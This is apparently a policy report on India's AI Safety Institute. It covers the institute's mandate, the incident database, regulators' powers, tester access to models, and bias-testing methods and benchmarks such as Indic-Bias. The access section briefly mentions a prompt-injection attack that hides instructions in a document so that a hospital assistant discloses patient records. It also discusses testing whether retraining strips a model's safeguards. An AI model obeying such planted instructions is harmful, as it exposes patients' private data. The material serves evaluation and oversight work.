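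On balance, a hub-and-spoke structure is a sensible choice for testing publicly available systems in Indian languages and in particular industries, since this work relies heavily on local knowledge and requires little secrecy. It is poorly suited to testing unreleased models and dangerous capabilities. For that, the institute needs a small laboratory of its own, with perhaps 15 or 20 permanent staff, who could also check the partners' work. Sahiba recommends something similar, a network around a strong research centre. The 2025 terms set out the network in some detail but include very little about the centre.

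### The institute in the 2025 Guidelines

The 2025 Guidelines, published that November, gave the fullest official description of the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired the drafting committee, whose members included Singh and Kalika Bali, the Mission's adviser on safe and trusted AI. The Guidelines proposed that the institute be the main body "guiding" safe AI in India, and recommended giving it resources for research and for developing draft standards, evaluation metrics, test methods and benchmarks. It would also give technical guidance to regulators and industry.

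These are successive stages of one job. For example, researchers might notice that lenders' AI systems turn down women more often than men with similar finances. They choose a metric, such as the difference in approval rates between matched applicants. They then develop a test method that specifies how to match the applicants and how many to include. A benchmark provides a fixed set of, say, 5,000 applications and a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same test. The institute could then draft a standard requiring the gap to stay below two percentage points.

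At that point the institute would hand over to others. The drafting committee gave the Bureau of Indian Standards and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre the job of standardising test procedures. The Reserve Bank would decide whether to make the standard compulsory for lenders, because sector regulators keep their enforcement powers. The committee also advised regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless necessary, though it expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured.

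This division of labour works only if the regulator has the relevant power. Singh told the October conference that the Indian Council of Medical Research would be the main regulator of AI in healthcare, The Week reported. The council funds research and issues ethical guidelines, but the drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, licenses medical devices, including some software. If the institute sent a damning report on a diagnostic tool only to the council, the drug regulator, which can take the tool off the market, might never read it. Before testing in any industry, the institute's staff should find out who can order a repair.

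The drafting committee listed the institute among "advisory bodies", next to NITI Aayog and Sood's office. This was the closest O'Brien's question came to getting an answer, and it came eleven months later. But the committee also suggested that bodies such as the institute issue guidance notes, model codes or "master circulars" explaining how existing laws apply to AI, which could confuse companies about the institute's advisory role. Indian companies know master circulars as the documents in which the Reserve Bank collects its binding instructions, so a lender that received one from the institute might well treat it as an order. The institute could avoid this confusion by issuing such documents jointly with the relevant regulator and having the regulator sign them.

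The committee also said that police and other law enforcement agencies could work with the institute and the expert committee, using reports from the incident database to assess risks to power grids, telecoms networks and nuclear plants. This would give the institute some access to the reports, but not a right to read them all.

### What the white paper keeps, adds and drops

The table sets the two plans of 2025 beside press accounts of the white paper.

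| | January 2025 announcement | 2025 Guidelines | White paper, in press accounts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Incubated by the IndiaAI Mission | An institution under the Mission | Supports the Mission; home not given | Unclear |
| Structure | Hub and spoke | Hub and spoke as an option, with a secretariat | Not mentioned | Dropped or taken for granted |
| Testing AI systems | Not mentioned | One function among many | First duty, as "primary centre" across sectors | Kept and made central |
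| Research | Main activity, on Indian data | Wide, including effects on jobs and competition | Less prominent | Reduced |
| Standards and benchmarks | Not mentioned | Drafts standards, metrics, test methods and benchmarks | Works with standards bodies abroad | Reduced |
| Tools | Partners' projects | Bias, fairness and explainability; tools for police | Content authentication, bias and cybersecurity | Kept, with a different emphasis |
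| Reports to government | Not mentioned | Risk assessments and updates on industry compliance | Risk reports and compliance reviews | Kept, with fuller reviews of compliance |
| Guidance on existing law | Not mentioned | Guidance notes, model codes and circulars | Not mentioned | Apparently dropped |
| Work abroad | Not mentioned | Represents India in the international network | Works with foreign institutes | Kept |
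| Enforcement | Not mentioned | Sector regulators | No power for the institute | Kept |

A short news report can easily leave out a detail such as the hub-and-spoke structure, so the apparent omissions are weak evidence that Sood's office changed the plan. The evidence that testing became more prominent is stronger. In January 2025 the IndiaAI Safety Institute was a way of organising research. By November testing was one of its functions, and the white paper puts it first.

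This could cause trouble for a network recruited in 2025. Universities reward researchers for new methods, whereas a testing service has to apply the same method to every system with equal care, keep the results confidential and meet deadlines. A good research partner may not do this work well, or may not want to do it. Before assigning any tests, the hub should ask the cells to repeat one another's work on a public model and check whether their scores agree.

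The earlier plans also help explain the white paper's use of "ensuring", the best textual support for reading the institute as a gatekeeper. The January 2025 press release described the IndiaAI Safety Institute as working "towards ensuring safety, security and trust in AI", and the May call made it responsible for ensuring that people in India develop and use AI safely. Officials used this language while planning a body without regulatory powers. Sood's office probably took the word from them and meant no more by it than they did.

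### "Instituted" or still to be established

Official statements disagree about whether any of this had produced an institute:

- **30 January 2025:** Vaishnaw announced that India "is establishing" an AI safety institute.
- **9 May 2025:** IndiaAI's call for partners treated the institute as one that "has been established".
- **7 October 2025:** Singh counted it among the mechanisms that India already had in place.
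- **November 2025:** S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, wrote in the foreword to the 2025 Guidelines that the Mission "has instituted" it. The main text calls it "recently established".
- **15 February 2026:** a backgrounder by the Government of India spoke of "establishing new institutions", with the institute as one of three examples.

Reports of the white paper best fit the last of these. BABL AI's *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design* groups the institute with the governance group and the expert committee, neither of which existed in January 2026.

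The February backgrounder is the least reliable item on the list. It summarizes the 2025 Guidelines, but its introduction doesn't match the rest of its contents. Its recommendations are to "establish" the group and "constitute" the expert committee, but only to "provide adequate resources" to the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Its action plan, like the original's, lists the group and the committee, but not the institute, as bodies to set up. Whoever wrote the introduction probably lumped all three together.

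Krishnan and Singh were in a much better position to know, since one headed the ministry and the other the Mission. They also had an interest in presenting the institute as finished, because Delhi was due to host an international AI summit in February 2026. By the end of 2025 the IndiaAI Safety Institute had a name, a mandate, a parent organisation and a call for partners, which may be all that Krishnan meant by "instituted". The statements of 2025 do not mention a founding order, a director or a completed test.

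The most likely explanation is that the government had created a programme and called it an institute. The difference hardly matters to someone running a research project, but a developer asked to hand over a confidential model needs to know which legal body is signing the agreement and who will be liable for a leak. A programme inside the five-year IndiaAI Mission could also run out of funds in 2029 unless the government renews it or gives the institute its own budget.

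## Choosing which AI systems to test and getting access to them

India uses far more AI systems than any institute could test, so the institute's staff need a rule for choosing. Suppose they can run ten full tests a year and are considering the four systems below. The figures are invented.

| System | People affected each year | Typical harm from an error | Who might ask for a test | How errors come to light |
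|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare eligibility model | 4 million | A family loses its benefits | The state government that uses it | Claimants complain, but few know that a model was involved |
| Bank's credit model | 600,000 | A lost loan | The Reserve Bank | Applicants rarely learn how others fared |
| Hospital diagnostic tool | 30,000 | A missed cancer | The drug regulator | Doctors notice months later |
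| Foreign general-purpose chatbot | 50 million | Usually minor, occasionally dangerous advice | MeitY | Users post screenshots and newspapers pick them up |

If systems are ranked by the severity of possible harm, the hospital tool should be tested first, because one error can kill. If they are ranked by the number of people affected, the chatbot comes first. If testing follows regulators' requests, the bank's system would probably come first, since the Reserve Bank has long experience of supervising lenders' technology. Ranking by reported incidents would again favour the chatbot, because its mistakes are the easiest to see.

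None of these rules puts the welfare model first, although it may well do the most damage. If it wrongly rejects 2% of claimants, 80,000 families lose their benefits every year. If a diagnostic tool misses a cancer in 1 patient in 1,000, 30 people go undiagnosed. Someone has to judge how to weigh 80,000 lost benefits against 30 missed cancers, but at least others could see the comparison.

Because error rates aren't known before testing, the institute could start with a quick check of perhaps 200 cases per system. That would be enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 10% one, but not from a 3% one. It could then run the full tests on the systems that seem to have the highest error rates.

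Official guidance leans towards prioritising systems by the severity of harm. The Government of India's 2025 Guidelines advise regulators to prioritise "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". Lost benefits would qualify as a threat to livelihood. The drafting committee also wanted a risk classification for India based on evidence of actual harm, which the Government of India's February 2026 backgrounder still listed as a short-term task. However, evidence of past harm is a poor guide to new systems. An AI agent released last month has no record of failures, and an institute that waits for one would test the agent only after it had failed in use.

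Taking requests from regulators is practical because a regulator can usually get access to the system and act on the result. But a regulator will ask only about its own industry and may be reluctant to ask about a product it has already approved.

A mixed rule would probably work best. The institute might assign five of the ten tests by estimated harm (severity times the number of people affected), two in response to regulators' requests and two in response to reported incidents. It could choose the last system at random from all high-risk systems, because the other nine choices depend on somebody already suspecting a problem. Choosing at random requires a list of those systems. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes a "Public Sector AI Watch", a register of the AI systems that government bodies use on the public, including those for welfare and medical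 diagnosis. The register would cover two of the four systems here if the hospital is public.

### What the incident database would contribute

The institute would learn about failures mainly from the incident database. According to Public TV, the white paper would have the database accept reports from organisations and researchers. The 2025 Guidelines would also let individuals report, so a rejected claimant could report directly under that plan but might need a charity's help under the white paper.

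The 2025 plan is for a federated database. Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and a central system would query them. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has drafted such a format for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. The February backgrounder scheduled only the groundwork for the national database for the short term, and its operation for the medium term.

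A useful record would describe more than the harm. Raju and Ravindran of IIT Madras define an incident by the event that triggered it, the component at fault and the principle it violated. For the welfare model, the event might be the rejection of 300 widows in one district, the component might be an out-of-date list of deaths, and the principle might be fairness. With that record, a tester could start with the list of deaths instead of the whole system.

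The white paper can only partly follow the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to Raju and Ravindran, the OECD's monitor collects incidents solely from news articles, and the language model that sorts them is prone to mislabelling. The Indian database would rely on submitted reports, so it would have to borrow the OECD's definitions and categories more than its collection method. The 2025 Guidelines quote the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires that harm has occurred, but their own glossary also includes malfunctions that could "potentially" cause harm. The wider definition is better for choosing tests because the institute should also hear about failures that hurt nobody, such as when a diagnostic tool misses a tumour but a radiologist catches it.

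Because reporting would be voluntary, the number of reports about a system would be a poor measure of the harm it causes. Suppose the welfare model wrongly rejects 80,000 families and one case in 4,000 is reported, while the chatbot gives dangerous advice to 2,000 people and one in ten reports it. The database would then hold 20 reports about the welfare model and 200 about the chatbot, although the welfare model made 40 times as many harmful errors. Companies with good internal monitoring would also report more failures than companies that don't look for them.

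Raju and Ravindran found the same weakness in existing databases. They recommend requiring developers and users of high-risk public systems to file reports, and running automated searches of news and court records. The 2025 drafting committee, which Ravindran chaired, adopted the federated design a month after the paper appeared but kept reporting voluntary, "without the threat of penalties".

That promise could conflict with the institute's testing. A hospital that reports a failure in confidence will regret it if a tester then examines its system and sends the findings to the regulator. The institute could reduce this problem by using reports to choose a type of system, then testing several products of that type at different hospitals. It could also agree with regulators that they will not treat a voluntary report as grounds for a penalty, but can still punish the underlying fault if they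 find it another way.

The 2025 plan has another gap. The drafting committee wanted companies' complaints procedures to be separate from the incident database. This makes sense for confidentiality, but most people who are harmed will complain only to the bank or hospital involved. Unless the organisations that receive these complaints forward at least anonymous totals, the largest source of evidence will never reach the institute.

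Raju and Ravindran recommend that an independent ombudsman run the database, but elsewhere they suggest "a dedicated entity such as India's AI Safety Institute". An ombudsman seems the better choice, because a body that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models would be tempted to go easy on them when classifying their failures.

### Who deals with what

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days, under directions it issued in 2022. The 2025 Guidelines treat these duties as covering AI systems built into cloud services, financial technology and critical infrastructure.

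The duties don't help a woman whom a credit model has unfairly rejected, because nobody has breached a system. Raju and Ravindran consider CERT-In's rules insufficient for AI because many of AI's harms aren't cyber threats in the usual sense.

CERT-In is also much more developed than the institute. It had run exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, according to ANI's July report, *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). The institute would gain little by building a second emergency response service.

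A sensible division of work would have CERT-In handle emergencies and the institute investigate technical questions that take longer to answer. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and gets a hospital's AI assistant to disclose patient records, CERT-In would help the hospital contain the breach. The institute would then test whether assistants in other hospitals are vulnerable to the same attack, and the health authorities would decide what hospitals must change. For a biased credit model, the institute would work with the Reserve Bank, without CERT-In.

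### Levels of access

Once the institute has chosen a system, its findings depend on how much of that system the testers can see.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can establish | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer does | How it treats ordinary users on a given day | Why it gave an answer, and whether the version has changed |
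| Developer interface with adjustable safeguards | Send thousands of queries to a fixed version, with filters on or off | Error rates, and what the model can do if its filters fail | Training data and results for real users |
| Internal documents and logs | Read the company's own tests, complaints and past decisions | What happened to real people and what the company knew | Anything the company didn't record or chose to withhold |
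| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Run, alter and examine the model on the institute's own computers | Whether retraining removes the safeguards, and sometimes why the model fails | How people use it in practice |

For the chatbot, the second level is much more useful than the first. If testers using the public interface ask for help with an attack on a power station and get a refusal, they can't tell whether the model can't produce the answer, was trained to refuse, or produced a full answer that a separate filter blocked. In the last case, a single fault in the filter would expose the answer. If the developer switches off the filter for a test account, the testers can see whether it was blocking an answer.

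Testers who have a model's weights can also check how much retraining it takes to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and they don't have to show the developer their questions. But thieves and foreign governments want such weights, so the institute would need a secure laboratory to hold them, which the hub-and-spoke plan lacks.

The order is different for the welfare model. Testers would learn almost nothing from its weights about the out-of-date list of deaths or the clerk who never overrides a rejection. They would learn more from 5,000 past decisions, with the claimants' names removed and the results of any appeals attached. The hospital tool's testers need stored scans from patients whose diagnosis doctors have since confirmed. The institute should ask for the access it needs to answer its question, and a request for 5,000 records is also much easier to grant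 than one for "full access".

### What could oblige a developer to cooperate

The institute has no known power to demand access to AI systems. Under the 2025 Guidelines, companies should show that they comply with the law when "relevant agencies or sectoral regulators" ask them to, but the institute is an advisory body. Its staff would therefore do better to send requests through a body with legal powers.

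Those powers are strongest in finance. According to the 2025 Guidelines, the Reserve Bank's 2016 cybersecurity framework requires banks to monitor their systems and report incidents, and its 2022 digital lending guidelines require transparency and accountability in automated decisions. The securities regulator requires stock exchanges and other firms to assess their vulnerabilities and submit compliance reports, including for AI trading systems.

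Oversight is weaker in health. The Indian Council of Medical Research expects bias audits and independent ethics review, but sets this out in ethical guidelines. The Data Protection Board can investigate the misuse of personal data in any industry, but not a bad diagnosis from a system that used data accurately and lawfully.

Even the Reserve Bank's authority is mainly over banks. If a bank bought its credit model from a software company, the Reserve Bank can ask it for documents that it has never seen. A committee that the Reserve Bank set up recommended in August 2025 that lenders' AI policies cover oversight of suppliers. In practice, this should mean a purchase contract that lets the bank, the Reserve Bank and anyone the Reserve Bank appoints test the model. The Reserve Bank could then appoint the institute.

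Public purchasing could do the same for the welfare model and for public hospitals. A tender might require the supplier to keep a copy of every version, store decision records for three years, report failures, and give the institute a test account. The department needs no new law to write these terms, but it needs officials who know what to ask for. The 2025 Guidelines say that officials often lack the technical grounding to evaluate AI purchases, and the white paper describes a similar shortage of expertise in public agencies, according to DT Next. The institute could help by drafting a standard clause. For systems that departments have already bought, the clause would apply only when their contracts come up for renewal.

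Companies outside these industries would have to cooperate voluntarily. Press accounts give no details of the incentives that the white paper offers them, but the 2025 Guidelines suggest four:

- places in regulatory sandboxes, where a company can try out a product with some legal immunity
- public recognition through certificates, ratings or government endorsement
- technical help and toolkits
- venture capital directed to responsible companies

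The sandbox is the most promising of these incentives for the institute, because the drafting committee made immunity conditional on the company publishing what it tested, the safeguards it applied and the risks it observed. The government could also require a test by the institute. A certificate would appeal to a start-up trying to sell its first diagnostic tool to hospitals, but hardly to a company that already has 50 million users. All of these incentives attract companies that expect to do well, so the institute could get mostly good results while the companies with the worst systems never apply.

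### Foreign developers

Most of the powerful models that Indians use come from abroad. Chetan Mangalwedhe, the head of a technology company, says in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He would keep regulation voluntary for the models themselves and make it binding where companies use them for hiring, credit, insurance and public services. But for the most advanced models, Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants a regulator that can demand tests, order fixes and delay a release.

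Mangalwedhe's approach fits India's existing powers better, since an Indian bank can't ignore the Reserve Bank. However, a bank that built its loan assistant on an American model can give testers its logs and a developer account, but not the model's weights or the developer's own safety tests, because it doesn't have them.

India can bind foreign companies when it has a specific rule. Since February 2026, platforms such as X and Instagram have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). India has no comparable rule on access for testers, and MeitY has delayed the consultation paper that might propose one.

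At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon joined Indian developers such as Sarvam AI in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* reports. The two commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that they cover data on real-world AI use and evaluations in more languages and contexts. A company can do both itself without giving Indian officials access to its model. But the institute could use the language commitment to negotiate access. In exchange for a developer account with adjustable safeguards, it could offer a test in Santali or Bhojpuri that the company can't easily write.

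Tech Observer reports that the American institute, now called CAISI, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Because CAISI is part of the government these companies operate under, they have reasons to cooperate with it that an Indian institute can't offer.

The developer's government can also restrict India's access. *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reports that in April 2026 India was negotiating with both Washington and Anthropic for Indian companies to use Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. By July, American restrictions on its successor, Mythos 5, had led MeitY to check critical software with other companies' models, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026). India wanted to use Mythos to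 find flaws in software, not to test the model itself. But if the developer's government can block ordinary use, it can presumably also block the deeper access that testers need.

In *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, Chaudhuri (2026) argues for a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States. India has sought assurances against sudden cut-offs, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*. Indian negotiators could ask for testing rights in the same talks.

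Until then, the institute can test any foreign product through its public interface. It should get written permission first if it can, because many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the company may close the account during the test. Where a developer has published its model's weights, the institute can download the model and test it without the developer's help.

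### One complaint from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a bank's app has refused loans to 31 of the 40 members of a women's savings group in Madhya Pradesh, but to few members of the local traders' association, who are mostly men with similar incomes. An Indian software company supplied the bank's credit model.

1. **The complaint.** The women complain to the bank, which has to deal with complaints under banking rules. It checks that the model ran as designed and rejects them. Nobody has a duty to look for a pattern across the 31 cases.
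2. **The report.** The group tells a charity, which submits a report to the incident database. The charity didn't have to, and neither did the bank. CERT-In's six-hour rule doesn't apply, because there was no security incident.
3. **The referral.** The database's operator notices two similar reports from other states and alerts the institute. Nothing in the published plans obliges the operator to do so.
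4. **The choice.** The institute puts the model on its list of ten tests. It could lawfully have ignored the alert.
5. **Access.** The bank refuses to share its records with the institute. The Reserve Bank can demand them for its own supervision, but has no duty to do so at the institute's request, and the two bodies would have to settle whether confidentiality rules allow it to pass them on. The software company owes the bank only what their contract says.
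6. **The test.** The institute gets 10,000 past applications and finds that the model approved 61% of men and 52% of women with similar finances. It has to report to policymakers under its mandate, but the mandate contains no express duty to send this result to the Reserve Bank or to tell the women.
7. **The decision.** The Reserve Bank receives the report anyway. It has the authority to act but may decide not to. In its August 2025 report, the Reserve Bank's own committee even recommended a "tolerant" stance towards a lender's first or one-off AI failure.
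8. **The repair.** The Reserve Bank orders the bank to correct the model, and the bank now has to obey. Unless the order says so, it need not reconsider the 31 refusals, and nobody has to test the new version.

The bank has a clear legal duty to respond at the first and last steps, but the steps in between depend on voluntary cooperation. A written agreement between the institute and the Reserve Bank could close most of the later gaps without a new law, if it covered requests for records, the delivery of results, a deadline for replies and a second test after any repair. The institute would need a similar agreement with each regulator, and the Reserve Bank is the obvious one to start with because it has the power both to get the records and to order the repair.

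## Testing AI systems for bias

A bias test measures whether an AI system treats one group worse than another group in the same position. Testers collect comparable cases from both groups, work out the right decision for each case, and count the system's mistakes for each group. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whom to compare and which mistakes to count. The institute will find only some guidance on these choices abroad, and little from its British counterpart, whose remit excludes bias.

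### Users and the people decided about

The white paper distinguishes between AI users and AI subjects, and this distinction determines whose mistakes matter in a bias test. In healthcare and public safety, Indian citizens are often subjects who cannot contest the outcome, according to Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026). AMLEGALS reports that people affected by high-impact systems should get explanations good enough to support a review or appeal.

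*How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes two systems used in Indian welfare schemes that harmed the people subject to them. Samagra Vedika, an AI verification system in Telangana, cut people off from food, and a family-ID database in Haryana marked living people as dead. The officials using these systems may not have noticed anything wrong.

Under India's data protection act, a patient classified by a medical AI system has no right to contest the classification itself, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). She does have rights to information, and anyone who uses her data to make a decision about her must keep the data accurate and complete. That duty could help a widow whom a database lists as dead, but it would not help a woman whose record is correct but whom the model scores badly because of where she lives.

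Since complaints reveal few of these errors, the institute has to go through the rejected applications itself.

### What foreign tests miss

Most research on bias in language models uses Western categories, chiefly race and gender. Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2023) compiled *Indian-BhED*, a dataset of Indian stereotypes about caste and religion, along with examples that reverse them. Most of the models they tested strongly tended to produce these stereotypes, more so than stereotypes about gender or race. A developer could therefore sell a model in India that passes an American bias test but still produces stereotypes about caste and religion.

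Foreign testers also may not recognise details that reveal caste, such as a surname, a village or a traditional occupation. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) took prompts from news sources, removed the community's name, and counted how often a model could fill it in. In one example, about a community in Uttar Pradesh protesting against the rollback of an employment quota, the missing word is "Dalit", the name for the castes once treated as untouchable. The data cover 6 religions and 136 caste groups.

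*AMBEDKAR* counts every correct guess as bias, which seems too harsh, because a well-informed newspaper reader would make the same guess. Still, if a model can work out caste from context, deleting the caste column from a loan form may not stop it from treating castes differently.

Jain and Thakur write that global benchmarks also do not adequately test for India's dialects, its many scripts and Indian languages typed in Latin letters. They point to Svarah, a benchmark from AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, which measures how well speech software handles Indian accents. A welfare helpline that recognises speech accurately for callers from Delhi but not for callers from rural Bihar is biased by region, even if it has no data on where callers live.

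### The test in seven steps

Suppose a state uses software to decide which families get subsidised food. The institute could test it as follows.

1. **Name the decision and the harm.** The software approves or rejects a family, and the harm is that an eligible family goes without food. Wrong approvals cost the state money, but they are a different harm and need a separate count.
2. **Choose the groups.** Testers should write these down before they see any results. If they compare 24 castes with one another, they have 276 pairs, and about 14 of those would show a "significant" gap by chance even if the software treated everyone alike. It is safer to name a few main comparisons in advance and to retest any other gap that turns up.
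3. **Choose the measure.** The worked example below compares two.
4. **Collect the cases.** Testers draw a random sample of past applications from each group. Trained officers then decide who was eligible, without seeing the software's answer. Rejected applications need the most work, because usually nobody has looked at them since. For loans there may be no right answer to find, as a bank never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid.
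5. **Run the test.** The software should be the version in use, with the same settings. If clerks can overrule it, testers should count the final decisions too.
6. **State the uncertainty.** A sample gives only an estimate of the true gap, so the result needs a range.
7. **Report.** Besides the version and date, the report gives the number of cases, the error rate for each group and anything the testers couldn't check. It should also convert percentages into people. In a group with 500,000 eligible families, a gap of 4 percentage points means 20,000 more families without food.

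Testers should check for bias before launch if they can. The white paper warns, in a passage quoted by DT Next, that correcting bias becomes extremely difficult once "an AI system is trained or deployed at scale". There are no live decisions to sample before launch, but testers can run the software on old applications that officials have already decided and recheck the officials' decisions.

### A worked example

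The **selection-rate ratio** is the share of one group that the system approves, divided by the share of the other group that it approves. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The **false-rejection rate** is the share of eligible people in a group whom the system rejects.

The figures below are illustrative. Testers examine 1,000 eligible applicants from each of two groups and find that the food software wrongly rejected 120 in group A and 80 in group B. The last column has the same rates in a smaller sample.

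| | 1,000 eligible applicants per group | 100 eligible applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected, A and B | 120 and 80 | 12 and 8 |
| False-rejection rate, A and B | 12% and 8% | 12% and 8% |
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 1.4 to 6.6 points | −4.3 to 12.3 points |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.88 ÷ 0.92 = 0.96 | 0.96 |

The software passes the four-fifths rule, although it wrongly rejects eligible people in group A 1.5 times as often as those in group B. The ratio of the two groups' approval rates stays close to 1 because the software approves nearly everyone. Group A's approval rate could fall to about 74% before the ratio reached 0.8. The software would then be wrongly rejecting 26% of the group, more than three times group B's rate. The credit model in the hypothetical Madhya Pradesh case, which approved 61% of men and 52% of women with similar finances,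 would also pass, with a ratio of 0.85.

The ratio can also raise a false alarm. If 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible in one group and 500 of 1,000 in the other, software that makes no mistakes has a ratio of 0.63 and fails. The state government should then ask whether the eligibility rules are fair. For benefits with clear eligibility rules, the false-rejection rate is the better main measure. The ratio is still useful as an easy first check, since it requires only a list of decisions.

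To get the interval, testers first work out how much the gap would vary from one random sample to another. For each group they multiply the false-rejection rate by one minus that rate and divide by the number of applicants. They add the two results and take the square root:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.34 points

They multiply this by 1.96 to get 2.6 points, then subtract it from and add it to the 4-point gap to get an interval of 1.4 to 6.6 points. If they repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which applications were sampled. If every application came from one district, or the officers misjudged who was eligible, the true gap could easily lie outside it.

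With 100 applicants in each group, the same rates are inconclusive, because the interval runs from a gap of 4.3 points in group A's favour to one of 12.3 points against it. An official who summarised this result as "no bias found" would be wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 4 points, testers need about 880 eligible applicants in each group. A small tribe may not have that many in a year, so the institute might have to combine several years' records.

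### Indic-Bias

A chatbot doesn't approve or reject anyone, so testers need another way to find out whether it is biased. The most thorough Indian test is Indic-Bias, a benchmark that Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) used on 14 language models in *FairI Tales*. It covers 85 identity groups: 24 castes, 12 religious groups, 30 regional identities and 19 tribes.

The researchers asked annotators from different regions and communities to list stereotypes they had encountered. Five sociologists checked the list and helped choose situations in which bias might appear. This produced more than 1,800 topics. A team then wrote 50 sample scenarios for each task, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated many more, and human reviewers removed the bad ones. This left about 20,000 templates with blanks for the names of the groups.

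There were three tasks:

- **Plausibility.** The model gets two versions of one event and chooses the more plausible. In one pair, a Hindu man or a Muslim man is caught picking a tourist's pocket.
- **Judgment.** The model reads an ambiguous story about people from two groups and decides who was responsible, or who deserves a reward. Nothing in the story favours either.
- **Generation.** The model writes something longer, such as advice for an employee who keeps arriving late. A second model then judges whether people from different groups got equally good advice.

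To score bias, the researchers treated each choice as a match between two groups and ranked the groups by their wins, once for good events and once for bad ones. A group that ranks 3rd for bad events and 20th for good ones has a shift of −17, which means the model associates it much more with bad events than with good ones.

On average across the models, the shift was negative for Dalits and for people from Bihar, Jharkhand and the North East, and positive for Brahmins. In plausibility scenarios about crime, the models chose the Dalit version nearly 70% of the time and the Brahmin version less than 35%. The results for religion were less predictable, though the major religions tended to do worse than smaller groups such as Jains and Buddhists.

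On average, the models also matched groups to their stereotypes in more than half of cases. Choosing at random among the two groups and a refusal would produce a rate of 33%. The larger models were not safer, with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-27B reaching rates as high as 79%.

Nawale and colleagues regard refusal as the best answer to such questions. GPT-4o refused 90% of the plausibility questions about castes and bad events, while the largest Llama model refused about 1%. In a smaller trial, all four models refused more often when the researchers added "none of the above" as an option. Part of the measured bias therefore comes from forcing a choice, so the institute should publish the exact wording of its questions. The result still has value, because a random forced choice would not single out Dalits for crime.

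The study has other limits. It does not combine identities, so it can't detect a prejudice specific to, say, Dalit Christians. The judge in the generation task was Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models under test, although it agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time on a sample. The models are also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are several generations behind the ones Indians use in December 2026, so the institute should rerun the test on current models before drawing conclusions about them.

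### Does India lack benchmarks?

Indic-Bias, an Indian benchmark for bias, came out more than a year before the October 2026 conference, and Jain and Thakur list over a dozen Indian benchmarks and evaluation projects. So if safety includes bias, Mayank Vatsa's complaint at the conference that India has no AI safety benchmark of its own is not literally true.

However, their list supports a weaker version of his complaint, because most of the entries test ability. MILU, for example, has questions on 42 subjects in 11 Indian languages, and IndicGenBench covers translation and summarising in 29. A model can get top marks on both and still give dangerous medical advice. One entry, Patram-7B-Instruct, is an AI model, not a test. Apart from Indic-Bias, the clearest safety benchmark on the list is SangrahaTox, which uses pairs of images and prompts to check for bias and unsafe answers in a few countries,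 including India.

In August 2026, before Vatsa spoke, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI also launched Voice of India, a platform for testing AI systems under Indian conditions. It covers safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning as well as speech, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

Vatsa added that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India, according to Business Standard. If he meant that the leading developers don't rely on Indian tests to decide whether a model is ready, he may well be right, and more benchmarks would not change that. The institute could do more by choosing two or three existing ones, keeping them up to date and publishing results for the most popular models every few months, which would give developers a reason to care about the scores.

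### The telecom standard

India already has a national procedure for assessing the fairness of AI systems that make decisions. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the Department of Telecommunications, issued a draft fairness standard, TEC 57050, on 29 December 2022, after a public consultation that began that March, according to nasscom (2023). The final version is the Standard for Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems. OpenGov Asia reports that governments, businesses and non-profits can all use it, so it is not limited to telecoms. Independent Directors Databank lists fairness assessment standards among India's voluntary standards.

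Anyone who follows the standard has to complete a questionnaire about the risk of bias, choose fairness measures and thresholds, and then test the system and calculate a score (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026, *Nishpaksh*). Nishpaksh is an open-source tool that automates this process. Its questionnaire covers the whole system, including the training data, the screens people use and the human oversight. Its measures include the selection-rate ratio and the difference in approval rates among eligible people, which was 4 points in the worked example. The tool also gives 95% intervals.

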